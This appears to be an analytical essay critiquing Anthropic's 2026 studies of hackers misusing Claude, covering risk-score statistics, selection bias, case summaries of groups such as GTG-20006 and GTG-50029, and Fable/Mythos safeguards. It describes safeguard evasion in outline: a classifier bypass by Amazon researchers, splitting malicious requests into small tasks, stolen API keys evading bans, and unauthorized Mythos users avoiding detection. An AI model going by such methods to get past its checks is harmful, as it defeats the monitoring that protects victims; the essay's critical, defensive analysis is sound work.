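Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so an attack without a victim scores zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead because they wanted to notice people such as someone who had built working malware but had not been seen using it. An account can therefore score well above average without having harmed anyone. The researchers warn that the scores are "not predictions of whether an attack will be successful".

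### What the accounts wanted from Claude

| Activity | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection by any method | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or bypassing security software | about 55% |
| Hiding malicious code inside a legitimate program | 30.3% |
| Gaining higher privileges, or damaging systems | 22.5% |
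| Moving from one computer to another inside a network | 6.5% |

Most accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. About 560 used it to work on malware, while only 54 used it for lateral movement. Lateral movement, privilege escalation, data theft and damage together made up 8.7% of all observations.

The study is much better evidence of what detected hackers do with Claude than a selection of the most striking cases. It covers a stated set of accounts over a fixed period, including hundreds of unremarkable ones that Anthropic would never have written up individually, and the researchers applied the same coding scheme to all of them. The study can therefore give a figure like 54 out of 832, which case studies cannot. In both of the well-known 2025 intrusions that Anthropic reported, Claude worked inside victims' networks, and someone who had read only those reports might think this was normal.

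Anthropic had earlier given eleven months of the data, covering 793 accounts, to Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), an annual study of data breaches. To see whether hackers were using AI for rare techniques, Verizon's analysts counted how many known hacking tools already used each technique. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known tool or none. This supports OpenAI's 2025 claim that hackers were adding AI to old playbooks, but ATT&CK lists only known techniques, so a completely new one would have had no entry to match.

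According to Verizon, the coding also counted an account as using a technique whether Claude wrote code for it or carried it out as an agent. Someone who wrote a password-stealing program and never released it could therefore appear under "collecting data from a compromised computer". For the same reason, the 6.5% figure for lateral movement may overstate how often Claude was operating inside a network.

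### What separated high-risk accounts

The accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole set. Guru and colleagues found no other technique that predicted the score as well. The highest-risk accounts were also three to five times as likely as the rest to use Claude for logging in to other machines remotely, extracting stored passwords or installing web shells. But very few accounts used Claude for some of these techniques. Fewer than 12 used it for remote logins.

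Signs that security analysts traditionally rely on were much less useful. The number of techniques correlated only weakly with the risk score (0.27). Technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a short summary of the study, adds that the least skilled users had about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Users of the chat window, the API and Claude Code had similar risk profiles, and 80% of all accounts had misused Claude Code.

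The clearest example is GTG-1002, which received the maximum score of 100 even though it used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues attribute its score to the framework that let Claude link the stages of an attack. They also give details that the November 2025 report left out, which partly answers critics who had asked what tools the group used and what it stole. Claude Code ran on Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing. It exploited a public web server to pass commands to a victim's internal cloud systems, collected keys there and used them to gain further access. It then packaged tens of thousands of internal workflow records, which a human operator downloaded.

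The score only weakly supports the researchers' plausible conclusion that the people who gain most from AI are those who use it for hands-on work inside a network. Classifiers and investigators assign points for actual or potential harm, and someone moving through a victim's network is closer to causing harm than someone debugging a script. The link between lateral movement and high risk is therefore partly built into the score. Guru and colleagues avoided this kind of circularity for the skill grade by removing it from the score before testing its correlation with the other parts, but they report no similar test for lateral movement. The score also doesn't measure uplift (level 4), because nobody estimated what these users could have done without Claude.

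### The rise from 33% to 56%

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the study's first six months to 56.1% in the second six. If the two halves contained similar numbers of accounts, chance alone would almost never produce a gap this large.

Almost all of the movement was from low to medium risk. Verizon reported that less than 1% of its 793 accounts, or at most seven, were rated high or critical. The cut-off for medium risk must lie near the middle of the scores, since roughly a third of the accounts were above it in one half of the study and just over 50% in the other. Many accounts probably scored close enough to the cut-off that a few extra points would change their category.

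The techniques changed much less than the risk categories. The median stayed at 16, and Guru and colleagues call the shift in what users wanted "subtle". Looking up the accounts on a compromised system became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while tool-building fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. The researchers take this as a sign that more users had already got into a network. But the increases could also come from people writing malware that looks up accounts and sends out data automatically.

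Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk. It could even have produced the whole rise. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people misuse a model for hacking in each half of the year, and 300 of them do riskier work. Between the two halves, the developer introduces a classifier aimed at the riskier work.

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
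| Riskier users | 300 | 300 |
| Other users | 700 | 700 |
| Share of riskier users caught | 20% | 50% |
| Share of other users caught | 20% | 20% |
| Riskier users banned | 60 | 150 |
| Other users banned | 140 | 140 |
| Riskier share of banned users | 30% | 52% |

Riskier users rise from 30% to 52% of bans, even though the hackers have not changed. The number of riskier users who escape detection falls from 240 to 150. Someone looking only at the banned accounts would conclude that the threat got worse that year, when in fact the safeguards had improved.

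By the same arithmetic, if the mix of hackers using Claude did not change, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times better at catching riskier users, relative to the others, for their share to rise from 33.5% to 56.1%. Anthropic has not published detection rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether this happened. It is plausible, because Anthropic began building a classifier for large hacking operations after the extortion case, around the midpoint of the study.

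Changes in detection could also have raised the scores directly. According to Verizon, Anthropic's risk ratings used the number of "detection hits" on an account. If Anthropic added classifiers during the year, the same behavior could have produced more hits and a higher score in the second half.

Some of the rise is probably real, because Claude Code became generally available only two months into the study and hackers would have needed time to learn to use it. But the study cannot separate this effect from changes in detection, so the 1.7-fold rise in the share does not measure how much the danger grew.

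The same problem would be worse in a repeat of the study. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic is expanding its classifiers to catch the techniques associated with high scores. If these classifiers work, they should raise the share of banned accounts that are high-risk. Anthropic has also started blocking some prohibited requests to its most capable models as they arrive. This could lower that share by driving riskier users away before they leave much evidence.

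Anthropic's total account bans rose sharply over roughly the same period, from 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) to 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, 2026) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to a July 2026 update (Anthropic, 2026). These totals cover every kind of violation, so they are not evidence that Anthropic caught more hackers. However, they make it hard to assume that enforcement stayed constant while hackers changed.

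### Why a margin of 3 points is not enough

A statistician might attach a margin of error to the finding that 67.3% of accounts used Claude to write malware. For a random sample, the usual 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(0.673 × 0.327 ÷ 832) ≈ 0.032, or about 3 percentage points

The formula would put the true figure between 64% and 71%, but it accounts only for random sampling error. It is valid only if every hacker using Claude was equally likely to end up among the 832, whereas the study included only hackers who had been detected, banned and documented in enough detail.

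Suppose that half the hackers on a platform write malware, and that malware is easier to recognise than their other requests. The developer catches 40% of the malware writers and 20% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 hackers, it bans 2,000 who write malware and 1,000 who don't, so 67% of the banned accounts involve malware. The true figure for all hackers is 50%, far outside the 3-point margin of error. Collecting ten times as many accounts in the same way would shrink the margin to 1 point, but the estimate would still be about 67%.

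Verizon's analysts give a margin of error of under 1 percentage point for their breach figures, but they list biased sampling as a separate problem because some breaches are much more likely than others to reach them. The same caution applies to Anthropic's 67.3%, which is exact for the 832 accounts (560 divided by 832) but uncertain as an estimate for hackers in general.

### Accounts, people and successful attempts

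Guru and colleagues use "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably, and Verizon calls its 793 cases "unique threat actors". But one person can hold many accounts, as GTG-1002's operators and ScopeCreep's developer did. Guru and colleagues don't say whether Anthropic merged accounts belonging to the same person. If it didn't, a few hackers with many accounts could have a large effect on the percentages. Someone as careful as ScopeCreep's developer might not appear in the study at all, because an account with one short conversation would probably contain too little detail.

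The study's 67.3% figure is the share of its banned accounts that worked on malware, not a success rate. A success rate would need counts of successful attempts and of all attempts, and the study has neither. It does not give a success rate even at level 1, because its results do not separate requests that Claude fulfilled from those it refused. Verizon describes the same data as techniques for which hackers "sought" help.

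Heavy use of AI for an attack technique is not enough to show that the technique now works better. Phishing, for example, made up 44% of the break-in methods for which hackers used Claude, more than any other method. If Claude had made phishing much more effective against organisations, phishing should have caused a growing share of real breaches, but Verizon found that its share had barely changed in several years. The comparison is loose, because Verizon's breach data ends in October 2025 and leaves out fraud against individuals.

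A falling share is just as easy to misread. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, takes the 8.6% drop in phishing as a sign that hackers had moved on to more serious uses. They may have, but they could also have started writing their phishing emails with another company's model. The firm itself points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models and that more sophisticated hackers may deliberately avoid them.

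The researchers divided the accounts by date, not by model, so the first half of the study mixes misuse from before and after the release of Claude 4. Anthropic presumably knows which model each account used, and publishing the results by model would show whether detected hackers wanted different things from newer versions. Anthropic would also need to count refused and fulfilled requests to show whether those versions were harder to misuse.

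## Anthropic's September 2026 report: how far the intrusions got

Anthropic's study of banned accounts recorded what hackers wanted from Claude, but not whether they broke into anything. For most of the hacking groups it describes, the company's September 2026 report gives a rough number of targets and some of the break-ins that followed. None of the groups used Mythos-class models, the company's most capable tier.

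| Group | Organisations targeted | What the group got | What Anthropic left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | More than 20 | Mail from at least eight organisations, identity records from a North African government agency, and a software development kit for a drone's vision system | The total number of break-ins |
| GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist | 42 | Internal access to at least 14 | How hard the hacktivist tried to get into the other 28 |
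| GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group | About 50 | Student data from an education company, access to a retailer's live systems, and citizen records from a Southeast Asian government agency | The total number of break-ins |
| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in about four days, plus earlier victims | One AI vendor's access keys and 26 gigabytes from another victim, but no access to an unreleased Claude model | How many of the 30 companies the attack worked on |
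| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion gang | No total | Data from a technology provider, several software companies and their customers | The number of failed attempts |

All five groups reached level 3 because each harmed at least one real organisation. These outcomes were more serious than those in OpenAI's hacking cases, where investigators rarely knew whether anyone had been harmed.

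The report defines targets much more loosely than outcomes. The count of "more than 20" targets for GTG-20006 includes organisations that appeared only in the group's plans or reconnaissance. But Anthropic also wrote that the group had scanned the email and remote-access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations, so many of those scans apparently did not count as targeting. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* then said the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, which makes targets sound like victims.

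A target count might not mean much for the ShinyHunters affiliates. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched the code for passwords and keys that programmers had left there by mistake. Another broke into a single software company and took data from thousands of its customers, which could count as one successful attack or as thousands.

GTG-50020 had the clearest failure. It tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and none worked. Anthropic did not explain why, but one likely reason is that a key stolen from a customer only gives access to the models that customer is allowed to use.

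The report mentions no refusals in its hacking cases, although it mentions them in several of its influence cases. Readers therefore cannot tell whether Claude at first refused the hackers' requests or complied from the start.

### GTG-20006

Anthropic linked GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. GTG-20006 was mainly interested in Ukrainian officials and companies that supply military drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and spent several days working out the design of a drone's vision system from stolen software. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from the North African agency.

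The group also attacked hotel guests by breaking into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi. It redirected guests' traffic to its own servers, which showed fake repair or update messages meant to persuade them to install malware.

AI agents did much of the routine work. They registered web addresses for phishing, set up the servers, sent the emails and watched for people who fell for them. Inside some networks, Claude ran commands, collected credentials and moved from one machine to another. It also helped extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Scheduled jobs renewed the group's stolen access without anyone present.

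People still chose each target. Otherwise, according to Anthropic, the human operator mainly stepped in to improve the written instructions that the agents followed.

The group's most worrying use of AI was to keep its malware hidden. Agents checked whether security products recognised the group's programs. If a product recognised one, the agents altered the program, rebuilt it and checked again until no product did. Normally a new detection slows attackers down because someone has to rewrite the tool. Anthropic concluded that AI had "inverted the cost back onto defenders", but added that attackers could outpace detection "at least in theory". That caution is justified, because the company did not say how long a rebuild took or how often it worked.

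Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (31 July 2026), an account of the hotel campaign, supports part of this. Microsoft saw the group rapidly changing its main Windows malware, but also listed ways to detect the malware by what it does, such as installing itself as a service that starts with Windows. Rewriting a file changes how it looks to a scanner but not necessarily what it does, so defenders may have lost less than Anthropic's wording suggests.

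Anthropic did not say when the group started or stopped using Claude. Microsoft dated the group's AI-assisted operations to February 2026 and the hotel attacks to early May, and described the intrusions as ongoing at the end of July. The group therefore had help from AI for up to six months, though Microsoft did not name the model. The campaign continued without Claude if Anthropic banned the group before the end of July, but if the ban came later, the group may have had access to Claude for most of that time.

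### GTG-50029

The hacktivist targeted political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the software companies that served them. Clubic's *Un hacker français a utilisé Claude pour pirater des dizaines d’organisations*, which draws on reporting by Le Monde, adds that most of the targets were in France and on the far right.

The hacktivist usually broke in through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, which let them create an administrator account without a password. Claude helped write and debug the exploit and build a test site for it. The exploit worked on at least four victims' websites. Claude's agents also surveyed sites, reviewed code and checked findings from other AI models.

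The hacktivist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from one platform for managing election campaigns. Other victims lost donor lists, student applications, some of them from minors, and a mailbox of 15,000 messages. The hacktivist combined this data with tens of millions of rows from older leaks and, with Claude's help, built a search engine called "fafsearch". Anyone who found it on the dark web could look up a supporter of the targeted movement by name.

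The harm to those people is serious even if some of the 14 break-ins were shallow. One victim was the magazine Frontières, where the hacktivist had planted code in the comments section. According to Clubic, its founder told reporters that he had found no evidence that subscriber or payment data had been compromised. He has an obvious interest in reassuring subscribers, but his statement is consistent with Anthropic's account, in which the code at a media outlet profiled readers' browsers and searched for the editors' logins.

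The hacktivist presumably chose the targets, and the choice was clearly political. Describing its cases as a whole, Anthropic wrote that people had kept the decisions that mattered most to them, including whom to attack and what to do with the results.

It is less certain that the hacktivist worked alone or depended mainly on Claude. Anthropic described a single actor, but *Comment un hacker a constitué un gigantesque fichier de sympathisants d’extrême droite* (Paquette, 2026) left open whether it was one hacker or a team. It also reported that at least one other AI model, a Chinese one, had helped collect and sort the data.

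The hacktivist's use of a second model might explain a mismatch in the dates. Anthropic placed the activity in spring 2026 and wrote that the campaign had run for a month on stolen keys, but Clubic dates the construction of the hacking infrastructure from February to the summer. The hacktivist may have used Claude for only part of that period. This is a guess, because nobody has published when the hacktivist used the Chinese model.

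### New flaws, old techniques

Anthropic wrote that none of the hacking cases it described depended on an entirely new technique. Attackers still relied on phishing, stolen passwords and unpatched systems. This fits OpenAI's 2025 view that hackers were adding AI to existing methods.

But a familiar technique can exploit a zero-day, a flaw that no defender knows about, and two of the cases involved such flaws. One is the hacktivist's WordPress exploit. The other is GTG-10007's research programme, whose agents identified possible flaws in the software of network equipment and security products, wrote exploits for them and tested these on copies in a lab. The agents found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month through one workflow.

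A working exploit for an undocumented flaw seems to pass OpenAI's test of novel capability. The evidence that AI helped find the flaws is also stronger than in Google's zero-day case of May 2026, because Anthropic could follow the research in Claude's logs, while Google's analysts had to infer AI's role from the finished code. However, Anthropic described the dozen flaws only as "possible" and did not say how many were real or whether the products' makers had confirmed any.

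GTG-10007 also illustrates one of Anthropic's caveats, that autonomy and harm are separate. Thirteen of the group's agents ran on a schedule without supervision, but they collected public material, such as American government contract notices. The break-ins the group carried out by hand were inside China. Anthropic noted that people had directed every step of several of the most serious compromises in its report. In other cases, high autonomy and serious harm went together. For example, agents did nearly all the work when a ShinyHunters affiliate collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

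### Working under someone else's account

Several of these attackers used Claude through API keys they had stolen from Anthropic's customers. Anthropic treats any request that carries a customer's key as the customer's own, so an attacker's requests look legitimate and go on the customer's bill.

Anthropic listed three ways stolen keys benefit the thief: they can be resold ("loot"), someone else pays for the attack ("compute"), and the activity appears under the owner's name ("cover").

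Stolen keys make bans less effective. Anthropic can close a hacker's own account, which forces him to get another, but a stolen key belongs to an innocent customer's account. Cancelling the key may interrupt that customer's business, and the hacker moves on to the next key. GTG-50029 had software that searched for exposed keys, tested them and spread requests across them. GTG-50020 switched automatically to a victim's keys as soon as it had them.

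Stolen keys also get around some of the earlier safeguards. Blocking certain countries or checking new customers' identities does little, because the real customer has already passed those checks. Monitoring is also harder, because the hacker's requests are mixed in with the customer's ordinary work, which makes up most of the account's activity.

Even replacing a stolen key may not keep thieves out. A group called GTG-50021 sold what it advertised as cheap access to Claude, but customers' requests went to a different model. Software the customers had installed stole their Anthropic logins for sale to other resellers. Anthropic described similar malware that stayed on victims' computers and collected new logins after the old ones stopped working.

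It is hard to say how much extra time attackers gain by using stolen keys. The hacktivist's campaign used them for a month, and a ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks. Those periods are long enough to do a great deal of damage, but GTG-1002 may also have kept some of its accounts for more than three weeks in 2025. Anthropic did not publish the detection times needed to compare these cases.

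Clubic reports that Anthropic suspended the hacktivist's account once it discovered the operation. If the campaign ran entirely on stolen keys, it is unclear whose account this was. A count of banned accounts could leave out an attacker who used stolen keys, or include one of his victims.

The keys were stolen from Anthropic's customers, some of whom had left keys in public code, apps or websites. Anthropic said that nobody had broken into its own systems to get them. Preventing such thefts is therefore partly up to thousands of other companies.

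### Has AI closed the skill gap?

The report's boldest claim is that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Anthropic argued that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state hackers and individuals. Its examples were the hacktivist, the ShinyHunters affiliates and GTG-20006, all of whom ran multi-victim campaigns that would have needed teams of skilled people a year earlier.

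The cases support the part about labour quite well. One operator can't personally search 1.8 million apps or work through dozens of networks at once. Ordinary automation could have done some of this, but conventional scripts work poorly on unfamiliar systems, and the ShinyHunters affiliates often let Claude work out how a victim's network was organised. One affiliate went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

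The cases are much weaker evidence that skill no longer matters, because most of these attackers had plenty of it:

- GTG-20006 appears to be part of one of Russia's most experienced hacking groups.
- ShinyHunters was already known for several large data thefts.
- GTG-50020 had a history of breaking into hotel-booking and financial platforms.
- Two members of GTG-10007 were undergraduates, but they were studying computing. One had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

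The hacktivist is the only one of the five who might have been an amateur, but Anthropic did not report their background. They built a custom scanner, ran a team of agents and exploited an undocumented flaw, so they may well have been a capable programmer before using Claude.

Attackers who use the same tools can still differ in ability. The hacktivist got into party and media websites, while GTG-20006 attacked ministries and, according to Microsoft, compromised hotel networks in several countries. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates carelessly exposed the address of their own server and several passwords, a mistake a state service would presumably have tried harder to avoid.

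Anthropic's selection of cases makes the claim even harder to test. It chose the most notable and novel ones and acknowledged that they were not typical. If a thousand unskilled people tried to hack companies with Claude and 999 failed, the report would describe the one who succeeded. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, pointed out that Anthropic had given no broader figures on the scale of misuse, which would have helped readers judge how unusual the people in the report were.

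A proper test would need attackers of known skill, similar targets, and results with and without AI. Researchers could, for example, give beginners and experts the same practice network, let half of each group use Claude, and record how far everyone got in a week. If AI had closed the skill gap, beginners with Claude would do about as well as experts with Claude. If both groups improved equally, AI would have made everyone more dangerous without narrowing the gap.

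A rougher test would compare one group's intrusions before and after it started using AI heavily. Midnight Blizzard is a good candidate because it had been tricking people into approving its logins since August 2024, and Microsoft found nothing fundamentally new in how it did so in 2026. Any change in the number of organisations it compromised each month would give some indication of uplift, but neither Microsoft nor Anthropic has published those figures.

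There is at least an informal comparison for lone hacktivists. *Une hacktiviste supprime des sites de rencontres pour suprémacistes blancs* describes an activist known as Martha Root, who took about 100 gigabytes of data from a white-supremacist dating site and deleted related websites live at a conference in Hamburg. Her only reported use of AI was a chatbot that talked to the site's members. GTG-50029 took less data, between 12 and 26 gigabytes.

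This doesn't mean Root was the better hacker. Her data included profile photos, which take up a lot of space, and her targets were a few connected sites with poor security. She may also have used AI in ways that nobody reported. But a lone activist could evidently carry out a large theft without an AI agent doing the break-in. GTG-50029's campaign stands out for its breadth, with 42 targets, a new exploit and a search engine for the stolen data.

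Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic argued more modestly that the economics of attacks had changed. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* described the same cases as cheaper attacks rather than new ones. This claim is better supported. It also matters for small organisations, because a target that once didn't justify an afternoon of a skilled person's work may now be worth a few dollars of computing time, especially when someone else pays for it.

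### Why 14 of 42 is not a trend

GTG-50029 got into at least 14 of its 42 targets, or 33%. GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group of 2025, reportedly got into four of about 30, or 13%. The first rate is two and a half times the second, but this doesn't necessarily mean that attackers using Claude became that much more successful in little more than half a year.

The biggest problem with this comparison is the difficulty of the targets. Many of GTG-1002's targets, such as banks and government agencies, have security teams, whereas the hacktivist's targets included small political websites. Suppose that a single attacker, using the same model throughout, can break into 40% of weakly defended organisations and 5% of well-defended ones:

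| | Weakly defended | Well defended | Expected break-ins | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First campaign | 7 | 23 | 2.8 + 1.2 = 4 | 4 of 30, or 13% |
| Second campaign | 34 | 8 | 13.6 + 0.4 = 14 | 14 of 42, or 33% |

These invented figures match both real rates. The attacker chose easier targets the second time, and neither the attacker nor the model improved.

The two counts also differ because Anthropic counted confirmed intrusions for GTG-1002 and "internal access" for GTG-50029. Internal access could mean anything from a stolen database to control of a small website. The hacktivist's 14 successes were also not necessarily independent, since the same WordPress exploit accounted for at least four and some targets supplied software that other targets used.

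The hacktivist may also have had more time. Anthropic began closing GTG-1002's accounts within weeks, whereas the hacktivist may have been active from February to the summer. An attacker with several months to work through a list of targets will usually get into more of them than one with several weeks. The Chinese model may also have contributed more than Claude to some of the hacktivist's successes.

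The model versions are unknown too, so the hacktivist could have used a newer version of Claude than GTG-1002 did, or a smaller and weaker one.

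## No reported attacks on Anthropic's most capable models: what that shows

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic found no misuse of Mythos-class models, for hacking or anything else, apart from one case of illicit distillation. All the other misuse involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Mythos-class models have the company's strictest protections, so this is the closest the reports come to comparing models with different safeguards.

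Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 share the same underlying model but are protected differently. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, but only organisations that Anthropic has approved can use it. Fable 5 is on general sale, and classifiers check users' requests. If nobody uses Mythos 5 in an attack, the most likely reason is that attackers can't get access to it. Fable 5 is the better test of whether safeguards work, because attackers can buy access to it.

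### The exception

In distillation, a developer sends a "teacher" model many questions, collects the answers and trains a smaller "student" model to imitate them. Companies often do this with their own models. Anthropic calls it illicit when a company copies someone else's model covertly, without permission and on an industrial scale, usually through networks of fake accounts.

The exception appears to be Zhipu, a Chinese AI company known abroad as Z.ai. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu turned public data on software flaws into hacking puzzles and tried to collect leading American models' solutions to them. It started with Fable, but according to Anthropic, Fable's cyber safeguards degraded the attempt and Zhipu eventually gave up on that model. Its employees moved to Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker".

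This is the best evidence that Fable's safeguards made a difference, because the same people wanted similar help from two Anthropic models and Anthropic knew why they had switched. But it involves only one group, and Anthropic did not say how many useful answers Zhipu got from Fable before giving up. Zhipu also continued the project by collecting solutions from the other company's model and using Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them.

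Other Chinese companies stuck with Opus even when Fable was on sale. DeepSeek targeted Opus's reasoning in more than 12 million exchanges over two weeks in July, according to Anthropic. A company that wants to copy the best available model has an obvious reason to prefer Fable, so something probably deterred DeepSeek. It may have been the classifiers, the price, or the work of adapting software built for Opus.

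A second exception may be Moonshot, another Chinese company. The Next Web mentions White House claims that Moonshot distilled Fable, but Anthropic wrote only that the "vast majority" of the customer requests Moonshot forwarded to Claude over one ten-day period went to Opus.

### What Fable's safeguards block

Fable's classifiers look for requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that requests they block go to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that this happens in under 5% of sessions.

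According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's classifiers are meant to block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find flaws in a program, which could come from a defender. They also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably innocent. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model, so that someone who slipped past the classifiers would usually get only harmless help.

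Researchers at Amazon got past the classifiers within days of the launch. They prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. It then trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. At the end of June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak, a prompt that would unlock a wide range of harmful help.

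Anthropic's reply is a reasonable defence of Fable, since the bypass gave attackers nothing they lacked. But the 99% figure covers one technique that Anthropic already knew about, and an attacker would look for another. Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reportedly found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". This evidence is more independent, though it comes through Anthropic.

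If the classifiers kept hackers off Fable, some hackers should have tried it and been blocked. Anthropic published no count of such attempts. Its hacking section says it found "no malicious activity" on Fable or Mythos. That can't be literally true if "activity" includes failed requests, because Zhipu's attempt was aimed at Fable's hacking skills. The phrase probably means that Anthropic found no hacking operation that used these models. Hackers may have tried Fable and left, or never tried it.

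The fallback to Opus also complicates the count. If a hacker asks Fable for an exploit, any answer comes from Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not say whether it would record this as misuse of Fable or of Opus. Axios reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, but other people in the September report got a good deal of help from Opus models.

### Access to Mythos

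Restricted access is a good explanation for the absence of attacks with Mythos. Anthropic gave the first version, Mythos Preview, only to selected partners such as Apple, Amazon and Cisco, through Project Glasswing. Mythos 5 also went to a small group at first. *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that Anthropic widened access to companies' security teams in August. An attacker would have to deceive Anthropic, recruit an insider or steal access. GTG-50020 failed in all its attempts to reach a pre-release Claude model.

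In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that another group, members of a private Discord channel, had been using Mythos Preview without authorization since the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and had legitimate credentials. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* explains that the group guessed the model's online address with the help of data stolen from Mercor, an AI recruitment company. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group reportedly had access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

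The group apparently used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, so the incident is compatible with the September report if Anthropic counts only harmful use. But it shows that access limits can fail on the first day. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's systems. It also said it was investigating "a report", which suggests that it may have learned of the problem from outside.

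Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says that these users avoided questions about cybersecurity so that Anthropic would not notice them. This would be of limited use to criminals, who would have to ask about hacking at some point to benefit from Mythos. They could still use Mythos quietly for a few important tasks and another model for the rest.

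### Fable's short time on sale

Anthropic released Fable on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US government, which had learned of Amazon's findings, ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. that day. Anthropic restored access to Fable on 1 July.

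The September report covers December 2025 through August 2026, so Fable was therefore available for roughly 65 of those 274 days. Many of the cases happened too early to involve it. The hacktivist GTG-50029 was active in the spring, and Anthropic discovered or shut down four of its five biology cases in May. Attackers also needed time to adopt the new model, and investigators needed time to find them.

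Being new doesn't by itself explain why a model is missing from the report, though. One of the biology cases involved Opus 5, which Anthropic released after Fable.

### Price, and cheaper models that were good enough

Fable costs about twice as much as Opus 4.8, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the launch. The price might discourage small-time scammers, but it should matter much less to hackers who use stolen API keys. Fable was also included in several subscription plans at no extra charge in its first weeks.

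A better explanation for many cases is that attackers did not need Fable. The hackers in the report used other Claude models to break into government agencies and software companies. Someone whose instructions already work on Opus has little reason to rewrite them for a model that blocks even some innocent requests. Zhipu and GTG-50020 did want the strongest model, but Zhipu was trying to copy its abilities and GTG-50020 may have wanted something to sell.

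This explanation is hard to separate from the effect of the safeguards. A hacker might find Opus "good enough" only because Fable's classifiers block his requests, and he might switch to Fable if it had none.

### Misuse that Anthropic has not noticed

Anthropic has missed long operations before, such as the Chinese campaign against Vietnam that ran for nine months. An attacker who started using Fable in July could easily still have been undetected at the end of August.

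Forrester notes that Anthropic required all Fable traffic to be kept for 30 days, whereas some customers of other models have "zero data retention", under which Anthropic does not keep their conversations, so investigators can't search them later for patterns. The classifiers should also help, since every blocked request gives investigators a reason to look at the account that sent it. For these reasons, Anthropic may have been quicker to notice hacking on Fable than on Opus, which makes the absence of cases somewhat more meaningful.

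Anthropic could still have missed hackers who used stolen keys or split up their requests. According to the September report, the ordinary Claude models refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from GTG-30006, an Iranian group that was building spyware, but Anthropic's safeguards "performed less consistently" when the group split the work into small tasks. Anthropic published no similar figure for Fable.

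### How surprising is zero?

How much the absence of cases shows depends on how many one would expect if the safeguards made no difference. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a developer finds 40 cases of misuse, and its most capable models had 5% of the exposure, meaning 5% of the opportunities for misuse. A model that was on sale for a quarter of the period and handled a fifth of all use during that time would have about this share. If these models were misused and caught out as often as the others, the expected number of cases would be:

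40 × 0.05 = 2

The probability that all 40 cases involve other models is:

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13, or 13%

Zero cases would therefore happen by luck about one time in eight, which is too often to rule luck out. If the developer was also half as likely to catch misuse of the new models, perhaps because investigations were still running, it would expect one case, and the probability of finding none would rise to about 36%.

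| Share of exposure (invented) | Chance of zero cases with equal detection | Chance of zero cases with half the detection |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 67% |
| 5% | 13% | 36% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 13% |

The answer depends heavily on exposure, which Anthropic has not published. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) refers to a "relatively low adoption rate" for Fable, which would put Fable nearer the top of the table.

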